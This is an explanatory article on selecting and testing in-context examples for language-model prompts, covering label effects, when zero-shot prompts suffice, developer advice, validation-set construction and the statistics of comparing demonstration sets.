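# Choosing and Tuning In-Context Examples for Language Models

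## What an in-context example is and what a model takes from it

In-context learning means giving a language model a task by placing worked examples in the prompt, the text the model receives. The model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. When the prompt contains several inputs, each followed by its output, and ends with a new input, the most probable continuation is often the output that belongs to the new input. The method needs no retraining and sometimes only a handful of examples. However, the wording, number, order and labels of the examples can all change the answer, and much research since 2020 has focused on choosing them well.

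### A prompt for sorting messages

Suppose that a company wants to sort incoming customer messages into "urgent" and "not urgent". A complete prompt might look like this:

```
Sort each customer message as "urgent" or "not urgent".
Urgent means that the customer cannot wait until the next working day.

Message: The card reader in my shop has died and people are queuing.
Label: urgent

Message: Could you send me last month's invoice when you have a moment?
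Label: not urgent

Message: Somebody has changed my password and I can't get into my account.
Label: urgent

Message: Love the new colours. Will there be a green one?
Label: not urgent

Message: The parcel says delivered, it isn't here, and the wedding is tomorrow.
Label:
```

The top two lines are the instruction. The four input-output pairs below them are demonstrations, which many papers call "exemplars" or "in-context examples". Together, in that order, they form the demonstration set. The last message is the query, the new input that the model has to answer, and a good answer here is "urgent". A prompt with no demonstrations is zero-shot, one with a handful is few-shot, and one with hundreds or thousands is many-shot.

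The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted and that determine every computation, do not change while it processes this prompt. The next prompt therefore has to include the four demonstrations again for them to have any effect. In fine-tuning, by contrast, a developer trains the model further on labelled messages, which changes its weights.

A company with a year of support mail has far more labelled messages than it wants in one prompt. These messages are the candidate pool. The company should keep some labelled messages out of the prompt as a validation set for comparing demonstration sets. A model can also write the inputs, answers or explanations, and the resulting demonstrations are called synthesised. An output may include a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the answer.

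The practice spread after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues tested it with no demonstrations (zero-shot), with one, and with as many as its 2,048-token window would hold, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 64.3% with none to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with few-shot prompts. The advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompts often grew with model size. These results do not establish whether a current model needs demonstrations for a given task. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from its prompt or only recognised one it had met in training, and much of the later work takes up that question.

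### Four meanings of "negative example"

Writers on prompting use "negative example" for at least four different things. One is an example from the negative class in a yes-or-no task. In the message task, the positive class is "urgent", and the invoice request belongs to the negative class. It is still a good demonstration, and its label is correct.

An incorrect demonstration shows a wrong output and marks it as wrong. For example, a prompt might show the card-reader message with the label "not urgent" and a note that this label is a mistake. A contrastive demonstration shows both the wrong label, marked as wrong, and the right label for the same message.

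A failure case is an example that the model gets wrong with the current prompt. For example, a customer might write "No rush at all, but should the charger smell of burning?" and the model might answer "not urgent", perhaps because of the first four words. Someone notices the error and adds the message to the prompt, usually with the correct label.

A harmful demonstration is one that lowers accuracy on other messages when it is included in the prompt. Its label may be right or wrong; *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) is about correct demonstrations that lower accuracy. The burning charger message could easily become harmful if including it led the model to label every polite enquiry urgent. It would then be a member of the positive class, a failure case and a harmful demonstration at once.

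Some papers use the phrase "negative in-context examples" in another way. *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses it for inputs paired with labels from a different class, which the prompt doesn't mark as wrong. The method runs the model once with the normal demonstrations and once with the mismatched ones, then shifts the final answer away from whatever the mismatched prompt favours.

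Advice about one kind of negative example often fails for another. "Include plenty of negative examples" is sensible if it means messages that are not urgent, but risky if a reader takes it to mean wrong answers. "Label the negative examples clearly as mistakes" suits incorrect demonstrations, but would teach the wrong rule if applied to the invoice request. "Remove negative examples" is right for harmful demonstrations, but applying it to failure cases may discard the most informative messages the company has.

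### What random labels leave intact

A demonstration set shows which outputs are allowed (only "urgent" or "not urgent", not "high priority"), what kind of input to expect (here, short, informal notes from customers), and the format (a message followed by a label). It also shows the rule that links input to output, which is what most people have in mind when they write examples.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much each part of a demonstration matters by corrupting one part at a time. They used six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3, and scored each in two ways, which is why their abstract counts 12 models. Direct scoring uses the probability of each label given the input, while channel scoring uses the probability of the input given each label. They tested the models on 26 classification and multiple-choice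 datasets, but ran the two largest on only six of them. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, with either their correct labels or labels drawn at random from the allowed ones.

Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and prompts with random labels still did much better than prompts with no demonstrations. Scores fell further, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, when Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences from elsewhere. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under direct scoring, but by at most 2 under channel scoring. When the demonstrations contained only inputs or only labels, the models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse.

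The labels in a prompt can still matter. In a two-class task, a random label is right half the time, so a prompt with 16 randomly labeled messages still contains about eight correct labels, and the wrong ones follow no consistent pattern. When every label was wrong, one of the models, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points in classification. Random labels also caused some large losses that the averages don't show. On a dataset of financial news, GPT-J lost almost 14 points.

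A more recent experiment shows how much accuracy depends on which labels appear in the demonstrations, as opposed to whether those labels are correct. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reproduced the random-label result on small tasks, such as telling descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats, and then gave all eight demonstrations the same label. Accuracy on items of the other class fell to 12% or less in all six models, against 51–86% with a balanced set. With seven "cat" labels out of eight, Qwen3-8B still got 42% of the dog items right, but with eight it got none. This is an extreme case of label bias, a tilt towards one label that the prompt causes regardless of the query. All six were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and had at most 8 billion weights. In one instruction-tuned model, the usual chat formatting shrank the gap to 18 points. Still, a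 company that filled its prompt with only urgent messages, each correctly labelled, would run the same risk.

### What happens when every label is reversed

Random labels test whether a model copes with noise, while reversed labels test whether it learns a new rule, as *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) points out. In the message task, every label would be swapped, so the dead card reader would be labelled "not urgent" and the invoice request "urgent". A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of the words will answer as before, while one that follows the demonstrations will give the opposite answers.

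Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test on five model families with 16 demonstrations per class and 100 test items per dataset. They did not reverse the test items' labels, so a model that follows reversed demonstrations should score well below the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label reversed. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM went as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, did not drop below chance at any size. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a label's meaning appears with scale and that instruction tuning weakens it. The conclusion about tuning is less secure, because text-davinci-002 belongs to OpenAI's InstructGPT family and reversed its answers more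 fully than any PaLM model.

They also tried the irrelevant labels "foo" and "bar". Small models lost a lot of accuracy, while large ones lost very little. The larger models could therefore learn the rule from the demonstrations, so the finding of Min and colleagues, whose largest model was GPT-3, can't be generalized to what these models can do. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical account of a drawback to this ability, in which larger models take in more features of the prompt and are therefore more easily distracted by noise, including mislabelled examples.

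Newer models make the picture one of degree. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3 base models prompts with 12 demonstrations, once with natural labels and once with the two labels exchanged. They measured the margin, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the label that fits the demonstrations is than the other one. If R is the pull of the demonstrations and P the pull of the words' meaning, then

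natural margin = R + P  
exchanged margin = R − P

and the two measurements give both quantities. At 0.6 billion weights R and P were about equal (1.07 and 1.10), so exchanging the labels left the model undecided. At 8 billion they were 3.90 and 2.85, a net preference of nearly three to one for the exchanged label. Instruction tuning of the 4-billion model made both pulls about two and a half times stronger and hardly changed their ratio.

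Demonstrations with reversed labels often leave a model following neither the usual rule nor the reversed one consistently. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified film-review sentences with 92.5% accuracy after eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% after eight reversed ones. The paper's headline "override rate" of exactly zero is not evidence either way, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that with more demonstrations, models did better than guessing on reversed labels but then levelled off. Even at the largest prompt size, they were less certain than with normal labels. They learned arbitrary labels faster than reversed ones,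 so a company whose private rule for "urgent" clashes with the everyday meaning might do better with neutral names such as "queue A" and "queue B".

An instruction does not reliably settle such a conflict. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B sort reports of political violence in Pakistan, with written definitions and 20 demonstrations in the prompt. When they swapped category labels on the demonstrations but kept the original definitions, the score (weighted F1, where 1 is perfect) fell from .806 to .430. When they changed the definitions but kept the original demonstrations, the model scored .392 against the new definitions, and relabelling the demonstrations to match raised that to .793. Rewriting the instruction for the message task but keeping last year's demonstrations is likely to cause the same kind of problem.

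### The hidden-task view

One influential theory holds that the model uses the demonstrations to work out which task it is looking at, and then does that task with what it already knows. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a model in training must guess what sort of document it is reading in order to continue it. A short biography, for example, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 puts the highest probability on "Polish". In the theory, the probability of an output is an average over all the hidden tasks (they write "concepts") that might lie behind the prompt, each weighted by how well it fits:

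p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

Each further demonstration shifts weight towards the task that fits best. For a simplified kind of training text, Xie and colleagues prove that predictions become as good as possible as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each one adds more evidence about the task than is obscured by the unnatural jumps between examples. The inputs are evidence too, which would explain why random labels do so little damage. For example, sixteen customer messages labelled "urgent" or "not urgent" at random still make the task fairly clear.

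One result from Liu's experiments challenges this view. When the labels were an assortment of five nonsense words, the models gave those words 42–67% of the probability and the right answer less than 0.2%. A model inferring the task might have treated the labels as uninformative and fallen back on "dog" or "cat". Liu concludes that the models treat the labels they have seen as the complete list of permitted answers. This is a real problem for the theory as a description of what these models do. It is less of a problem for the proof, which assumes that the training text contained the task in the prompt, because that text probably didn't contain the task of labelling dogs "vex" and "orb" at random.

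Gao and Gao found a mechanism closer to a lookup table. In three models of 3 to 4 billion weights, each label's position in the prompt stores the class of the input before it. At the query, the model finds the positions whose class matches and copies their label. In one test with six demonstrations, replacing a single input with one of the other class, while keeping its label, moved the margin by 2.87, compared with 0.08 when the replacement was of the same class. So with invented labels, the models use the pairing of input and label. With ordinary words as labels, the lookup still operates, but the words' meaning also influences the answer by a different route, about as strongly in models of this size.

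## Deciding whether the task needs examples

The first prompt to test has no demonstrations. For the message task, this is the earlier prompt without its four labelled messages. Its accuracy on the validation set is the zero-shot baseline.

The baseline has to come first because a few-shot score means little without it. Suppose a company writes eight demonstrations and the model then sorts 91% of its validation messages correctly. The demonstrations could have added ten points, added nothing, or lowered the score from 93%, in which case the company is paying to process text that makes the results worse. The baseline errors also show what any demonstrations would need to teach. If the model already sorts every delivery complaint correctly, adding more of them to the prompt is unlikely to help.

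The zero-shot and few-shot prompts should differ only in the demonstrations. Since demonstrations show the form of the answer as well as the rule, the zero-shot prompt needs to state that form in words, for example "Reply with the label only". *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this design. Its base prompt asks for a yes-or-no decision, one of several options or a short fact, without an explanation, and its few-shot prompts add 100, 200 or 300 fixed demonstrations to that base. If the form of the answer differs between the two prompts, the comparison may mostly measure how well the scoring script parses each prompt's answers, as happened with a widely used maths benchmark.

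### School maths without worked solutions

In the early 2020s, the usual way to get a language model to solve maths problems was to show it a few problems with written-out solutions. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether newer models still benefit from this. They used instruction-tuned open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The test sets were GSM8K's 1,319 primary-school word problems and MATH's 5,000 high-school competition problems. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and to use mathematical markup to put its final answer in a box. The "zero-shot" prompts therefore contained no worked solutions but still had the model reason in writing.

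Demonstrations raised scores on GSM8K, apparently by getting models to state the answer last. Common evaluation software takes the last number in a reply as the answer. If a GSM8K-style problem asks how many trees workers planted in a grove that went from 15 trees to 21, a model that boxes 6 and then adds "so the grove now has 21 trees" would get no credit. Models that had seen demonstrations tended to copy their closing phrase, "So the answer is", which put the right number last. The demonstrations still helped when Cheng and colleagues blanked out the questions and solutions and kept only that phrase, but scores fell back to the zero-shot level when they blanked out the phrase too.

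After Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring script to read the boxed answer, the zero-shot prompt beat all the few-shot ones. But they had corrected only the zero-shot score, so the comparison now favored the zero-shot prompt. Their next experiment was fairer because they scored every prompt with the corrected script. They chose eight demonstrations by seven methods, including random choice, similarity to the query, length of reasoning, and several ways of balancing similarity against variety. For most models and methods, the demonstrations did no better than the zero-shot prompt, and sometimes did worse. When they varied the number of demonstrations for two Qwen2.5 models, almost every few-shot prompt did worse than the zero-shot prompt on MATH, the harder dataset.

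Cheng and colleagues found exceptions, which they attributed to noise. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with eight demonstrations, and choosing demonstrations with long reasoning gave two models a lead of about 0.2 points on GSM8K, or roughly three problems. Noise is the most likely explanation for gaps this small, but Cheng and colleagues ran each prompt once and did not measure how much scores vary.

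The paper's error counts suggest that prompts with similar scores can fail on different problems. Llama-3.1-8B got 91 GSM8K problems wrong with both prompts, 92 only without demonstrations and 91 only with them. The totals differ by one, yet adding the demonstrations changed the outcome of 183 problems. This fits poorly with the paper's claim that strong models largely ignore demonstrations. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that these models make little use of the demonstrations' content, since replacing half the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" rarely lowered accuracy much. A company comparing two prompts should therefore check which messages each one gets wrong, even if their scores are equal, because missing the message about the burning charger is worse than missing an invoice request.

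Weaker models did gain from worked solutions. Llama-3.2-1B improved significantly, as did the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, but the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without any, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model needs examples. The quality of the solutions also mattered somewhat. Demonstrations written by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max generally beat the traditional ones, and six from Qwen2.5-Max raised Qwen2.5-72B above its zero-shot score on MATH. These results all come from maths, where the correct answer doesn't depend on a particular person's or organisation's conventions.

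### Demonstrations for reasoning models

A reasoning model is trained to work at length before it answers, so a worked solution may help it less. In *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". They advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without examples. This is best read as the developers' warning about one model, since they gave no figures to support it and their own results include a "3-shot" score on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

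In *From Harm to Help* (September 2025), Wang, Liang and colleagues tested five smaller reasoning models on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each query, they searched a collection of 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put those in the prompt with their full reasoning, written by DeepSeek-R1. All five models did worse than with no demonstrations. One demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% on AIME and 1–5% on GPQA, while three lowered it by up to 35% on AIME and 4–8% on GPQA. Two of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the style of the demonstrations matched their training data.

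To explain the loss, Wang and colleagues split the model's work into two stages, reasoning and answering:

p(reasoning, answer | query, demonstrations) = p(reasoning | query, demonstrations) × p(answer | query, reasoning, demonstrations)

The demonstrations appear in both factors, so they can mislead the model at either stage. Sometimes the model treats a similar problem as the same problem and copies its steps. In one case, the demonstration and a query about divisibility by 22 both involved the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18, and the model did the same. Wang and colleagues count this as a mistake, but divisibility by 11 requires an 18–18 split when each digit appears once. The case therefore shows copying more clearly than harm.

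In other cases, the model fails to carry over a method that would have worked. In one query, the task was to find ways to choose chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has both neighbours chosen. The demonstration solved a related problem by listing every forbidden pair. The model should have listed forbidden groups of three, but it solved the problem as if no two neighbouring chairs could be chosen.

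When the model reasoned with the demonstration in view and then answered without it, its score partly recovered but stayed below the zero-shot score. Wang and colleagues then developed a longer procedure, Insight-to-Solve (I2S). The model first compares the query with the solved problem in writing. From that comparison and the solution, it writes an analysis of which techniques should carry over. It then reasons about the query with only the analysis in view, and answers from the query and its own reasoning. A variant, I2S+, adds rounds in which the model criticises and revises that reasoning.

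I2S beat the zero-shot prompt for all three open models in the main test, but it also calls the model several times per query. The fair comparison is therefore with a zero-shot method that does the same, such as sampling several answers and taking the most common one. The accuracies on AIME 2025, in per cent and averaged over five runs, were:

| Model | Zero-shot | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
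|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |

Wang and colleagues compare I2S with voting over three answers and I2S+ with voting over 32, because each pair uses about the same number of calls that include the query. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, I2S led three votes by less than one problem, and 32 votes beat I2S+ for every model. On GPQA, I2S led three votes by 0.2 points or less, though I2S+ beat 32 votes for two of the three models. The paper's largest gain, from 34% to 48% on AIME, was for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI does not class as a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained 2.7 points. So demonstrations need not harm a reasoning model, but most of the benefit seems to be available without them.

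Demonstrations made almost no difference when GPT-5 predicted which of two research ideas would turn out better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested the model with no demonstrations and with three, one from each level of difficulty. Adding the demonstrations changed accuracy from 57.7% to 57.9% at low reasoning effort, from 59.6% to 59.0% at medium and from 61.1% to 60.4% at high. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of such pairs did better than GPT-5, which suggests that models can learn the task from examples but that three in a prompt were not enough.

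Demonstrations can also cause large losses in models that are not built for long reasoning. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compared five models on one task, scored by F1. The best number of demonstrations was eight for GPT-4o-mini and zero for both Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B. Two demonstrations raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.34 and lowered that of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.27, so a prompt tuned on the smaller Llama could do much worse on the larger one. These tests predate GPT-6.2 and are a poor guide to any model they did not include.

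More reasoning may not replace demonstrations in the message task, even if it makes worked solutions unnecessary in maths. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with six ways of reasoning first, all without demonstrations, on five text-classification datasets that included news topics, sentiment and sarcasm. A chain of thought, or a vote over several chains, typically added 1–3% to performance on large models. More elaborate methods often added nothing, and many used 10 to 100 times as many tokens. A model also can't work out by reasoning alone that this particular company treats a third request for a refund as urgent.

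### What the developers advise

The main developers give different advice about examples, and none of the guides below includes measurements to support it. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for its o-series models such as o3, recommends trying a zero-shot prompt first and adding examples only if the output has more complex requirements. It also recommends matching the examples closely to the instructions, because discrepancies may produce poor results. The political-violence experiment described earlier, in which definitions and demonstrations disagreed, supports this recommendation.

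OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a general guide from the time of GPT-5.5 in 2026, still has a section on few-shot prompts and suggests showing a diverse range of inputs. Its sample prompt sorts product reviews into positive, negative and neutral. The instruction already lists the three labels and asks for a single word, so the model doesn't need examples to learn the format. The most useful example is probably the review that calls the battery life okay but the ear pads cheap, which is labeled "Neutral", because many people would call that review negative and the instruction doesn't specify which label is right.

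As of December 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* gives no general advice on examples. It recommends describing a project's coding conventions in words. For visual design, it suggests giving the model a reference image, which can convey details "that are hard to describe in words". The same reasoning applies to text examples, which can also show what is hard to describe.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its 2026 models, is more favorable to examples, calling them one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It recommends examples that are relevant to the real use, varied enough to cover edge cases, and wrapped in tags that separate them from the instructions. It also states that examples work with the models' built-in reasoning, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's warning. However, the two companies' advice concerns different models and different kinds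 of examples. Anthropic recommends giving a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer, which is closer to the short analysis in I2S than to the long solutions that did harm.

The strongest recommendation comes from Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a 2026 guide for Gemini models, which advises developers to "always include few-shot examples" and adds that clear examples can replace the instructions. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples*, however, tells developers always to accompany examples with clear instructions. The Gemini guide also warns that too many examples may cause the model to overfit to them, and its separate list of principles for Gemini 3 doesn't mention examples.

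Google's own illustrations only weakly support its advice to always include examples. In one, two examples teach the model to prefer the shorter of two explanations. In another, an example teaches it to leave out items that a restaurant customer did not order. A developer could probably get the same results by writing "choose the shorter explanation" or "omit items that the customer did not order", and should at least try that first. Starting with a zero-shot prompt is safer advice, because the baseline errors will show whether examples are needed.

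### A procedure for deciding

The evidence supports working in this order:

1. Write the instruction as if for a new colleague, with every term defined and the form of the answer stated. Run it on the validation set and read the replies as well as the score.
2. Separate errors of form from errors of judgement. Fix the errors of form in the instruction, the output settings or the scoring script.
3. For each error of judgement, try to write a sentence that would have prevented it. Add the sentence and run the test again.
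4. If the sentence is hard to write, or two colleagues would apply it differently, write a few demonstrations of that distinction.
5. Keep the demonstrations only if they beat the improved zero-shot prompt, and check which answers changed. Repeat the comparison when the model changes.

In the message task, the errors of form are replies such as "Urgent!", "high priority" or a full sentence. A schema for structured output prevents these more reliably than demonstrations do. A schema is a formal description of the fields and values that a reply may contain, and the developer's system holds the model to it. Anthropic recommends this for classification, with the valid labels as a fixed list. For the message task, the schema could be:

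```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "label": {"type": "string", "enum": ["urgent", "not urgent"]}
  },
  "required": ["label"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema can't help the model choose the right label. If the model misjudges the polite message about the burning charger, one more sentence in the prompt may fix the error: "Treat any sign of danger as urgent, however calmly the customer writes." Other cases are harder to put into a rule. Suppose the support team treats "Third time of asking about my refund" as urgent, but not "Still waiting for my refund, no worries", because experience has taught them which customers are about to leave. A definition that covered these and similar messages would be long and probably wrong. A few labelled messages from each side of the line are easier to write and check. Examples are also easier than a description if the company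 wants the model to draft a short reply in its house tone, since a phrase such as "warm but brief" could describe many different replies.

A current reasoning model doesn't need examples for the school maths problem about the trees. It can subtract 15 from 21, and "how many did they plant?" has one answer whatever the school's conventions are. The prompt needs only the question and a schema with a numeric field for the answer. The numeric field would also have prevented the scoring fault in GSM8K. With an older or very small model, worked solutions may still be worth testing. If the model does not reason before it replies, the schema should put a field for the working before the answer so that the model can calculate first. Even with a strong model, a demonstration is useful if a teacher wants the solution laid out with the steps and notation the class has learned. One solved problem can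 show that layout, and its numbers should differ from those in the query so that the model has less to copy.

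## Building the example pool and a test that can tell two sets apart

Every step of that procedure depends on comparing prompts, and a small or carelessly built validation set can make the comparison worthless. With 25 messages, one answer changes the score by four percentage points. In a typical case from *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores on 120 new examples differed by more than eight points.

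### Gathering and splitting the messages

The company should start with real customer messages from every channel the system will serve. Before anyone labels them, it should group related messages, such as near-copies, replies in one thread and complaints about the same outage. Software can find near-copies by turning each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A person can then review the closest pairs and delete the extra copies.

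Each remaining group goes entirely into the candidate pool, the validation set or a final test set, which nobody uses until the prompt is finished. If one complaint about Tuesday's outage is in the pool and a very similar one is in the validation set, a prompt that contains the first will probably get the second right, but that is little evidence that it will sort next month's mail correctly. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) took the same precaution by using 500 test tasks that shared no topic with anything given to the optimiser. The tuned prompt scored 0.781 on these tasks, against 0.702 for the original, a smaller gain than on the 24 validation tasks. For the message task, the company could reserve the most recent weeks of mail for the final test, since the system will have to sort future messages.

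Using the final test set during tuning can make its scores misleadingly high. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts for smaller OpenAI models. In one experiment, accuracy on the test examples was 95.3% when GPT-5 saw them as feedback and 73.4% when it did not.

The validation and test messages should be a random sample of real mail, or accuracy on them will not predict accuracy in use. A rare class may need extra messages. If 5% of messages are urgent, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 urgent ones, too few to measure what share of them the prompt misses. The company can add urgent messages from its support records, then weight each class by its real share of mail when it computes overall accuracy.

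### Checking the labels

Two colleagues should label at least some of the messages independently. Where they disagree, either one of them made a mistake or the definition of "urgent" is unclear. An unclear definition also needs to be fixed in the instruction.

Wrong labels are common even in widely used test sets. As *BigO(Bench)* (2025) recounts, Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that ten of these sets had at least 3.3% wrong labels on average. If 3% of a test set's labels are wrong, they may account for half the apparent errors of a prompt that scores 94%. Wrong labels have less effect on how prompts rank. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels of two full image test sets left the order of the models unchanged, and that the order flipped only after they gave extra weight to the mislabelled images.

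A test made of difficult cases can contain a higher share of wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this in image benchmarks built from items that models fail on. A company that collects its model's failures for the validation set should therefore recheck the label on each one. It should also recheck some of the apparent successes, because correcting labels only on the failures can raise the score but never lower it.

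Models can do some of this checking. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models together found 20 of 24 known faults in a benchmark, while the best single model found 13. The most expensive model cost less than $0.12 per task. Requiring three models to agree left fewer reports to read but caught only 11 of the faults. For short customer messages, it makes sense to have several models label every message and a person review the ones they disagree on.

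### Which messages are worth paying to label

The pool doesn't have to be a random sample, so the company can choose which of its messages to label. Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, proposed a method called vote-k, which looks for messages that resemble many others but not each other. It links every unlabelled message to its 150 nearest neighbours by embedding and gives each message *u* the score

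score(u) = Σ 10^(−c(v))

The sum runs over the unchosen messages *v* that have *u* as a neighbour, and c(v) is the number of *v*'s neighbours that vote-k has already chosen. Delivery complaints of a common type score highly at first. Once vote-k has picked one, the messages that have it as a neighbour count for a tenth as much, so the next pick is likely to come from elsewhere, perhaps the password problems.

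Vote-k uses this method to choose the first tenth of the messages it can have labelled. The model then answers the remaining messages, with the labelled ones as demonstrations. Vote-k sorts these remaining messages by the model's confidence and divides them into as many equal groups as there are labels in the full budget. It skips the most confident tenth of the groups and takes the best-scoring message from each of the others.

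On ten datasets, mostly with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, vote-k beat random choice by an average of 5.2 points with 100 labelled examples and 5.8 points with 18. On six of the ten, 18 examples chosen by vote-k did better than 100 random ones. Because 100 examples are too many for one prompt, the benefit at that size depended on filling each prompt with the labelled examples most similar to the query.

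Mavromatis, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) argued in *Which Examples to Annotate for In-Context Learning?* that vote-k still uses labels on cases the model can already handle. Their AdaICL method keeps the half of the pool on which the model is least confident. It then repeatedly picks the message whose neighbourhood includes the most hard messages that earlier picks didn't cover. With 20 labels and five demonstrations per query, AdaICL averaged 69.7% across three datasets and three embedding models, against 67.6% for vote-k and 64.5% for random choice. The embedding model often mattered more than the method. On a question-classification dataset, AdaICL scored 55% with one embedding model and 39% with another.

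Later methods use the same ideas. *FastGAS* (2024) divides the graph of neighbours into parts, picks examples from each, and reports better results than vote-k on seven datasets. *VIOLA* (2026), which works with video, favours examples that are typical and uncertain, then has the model label the rest of the pool. *Verb-ICL* (2026) treats the whole unlabelled pool as one long query and chooses the examples that best cover its words.

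Most of the measured gains come from models that did these tasks poorly without help. For a current model, labelled examples of easy messages probably help little, which favours AdaICL's approach. A simple version is to run the zero-shot prompt on a few thousand unlabelled messages with two different models, group the messages on which they disagree, and label one or two from each large group. Unusual messages outside these groups can be labelled later, since few future messages will resemble them.

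### How far one score can be off

The validation set is a sample, so another sample would give a different score. If a prompt gets a share p of n messages right, the standard error, a measure of the typical gap between that score and the true accuracy, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on 100 messages, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here about 72% to 88%. The company needs four times as many messages to halve the standard error.

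On small tests this interval is too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. For a prompt that gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics packages provide, or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval runs from 71% to 87% for 80 out of 100, and from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

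The formula also assumes that the messages are independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the related questions tripled the standard error. Fifty complaints about the same outage likewise give far less information than 50 separate messages, which is another reason to thin them out.

### The best of twenty equal sets

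Choosing the highest score adds a bias of its own. Suppose that 20 demonstration sets all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the company scores each on a separate batch of 100 messages. Some sets will be lucky. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the best score will average about

80 + 1.87 × 4 = 87.5%

The winning set appears 7.5 points better than it is, although all the sets were equally good. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula for this excess as the standard error times the expected maximum for that number of candidates. Any search over demonstration sets inflates the winner's score this way, and the inflation grows as more sets are tried.

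Scoring every set on the same 100 messages shrinks the excess. An easy batch raises all 20 scores together, so the excess comes only from luck that differs between sets. If d is the share of messages that exactly one set in a typical pair gets right, the excess is roughly 1.87 × √(d / 2n), where n is the number of messages. Sets with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors would differ on 32% of messages, which gives 7.5 points again. Sets that differ on 16% give 5.3 points.

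| Messages | Standard error at 80% | Excess, separate batches | Excess, shared batch (sets differ on 16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 800 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

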